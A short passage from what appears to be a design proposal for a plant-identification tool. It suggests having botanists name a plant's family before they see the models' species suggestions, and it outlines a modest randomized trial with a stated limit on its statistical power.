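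The tool could ask the botanist for the plant's family before revealing the two suggested species. This would take a few seconds and give the botanist a partial judgement to compare with the models' answers, but it is an untested compromise between judging first and seeing the suggestions immediately. The project could try the extra step on a random half of 200 photographs of known species. A trial of this size could detect only a difference in accuracy of roughly 12 points or more, so the project should also compare how long the botanists take and how often they choose "neither".
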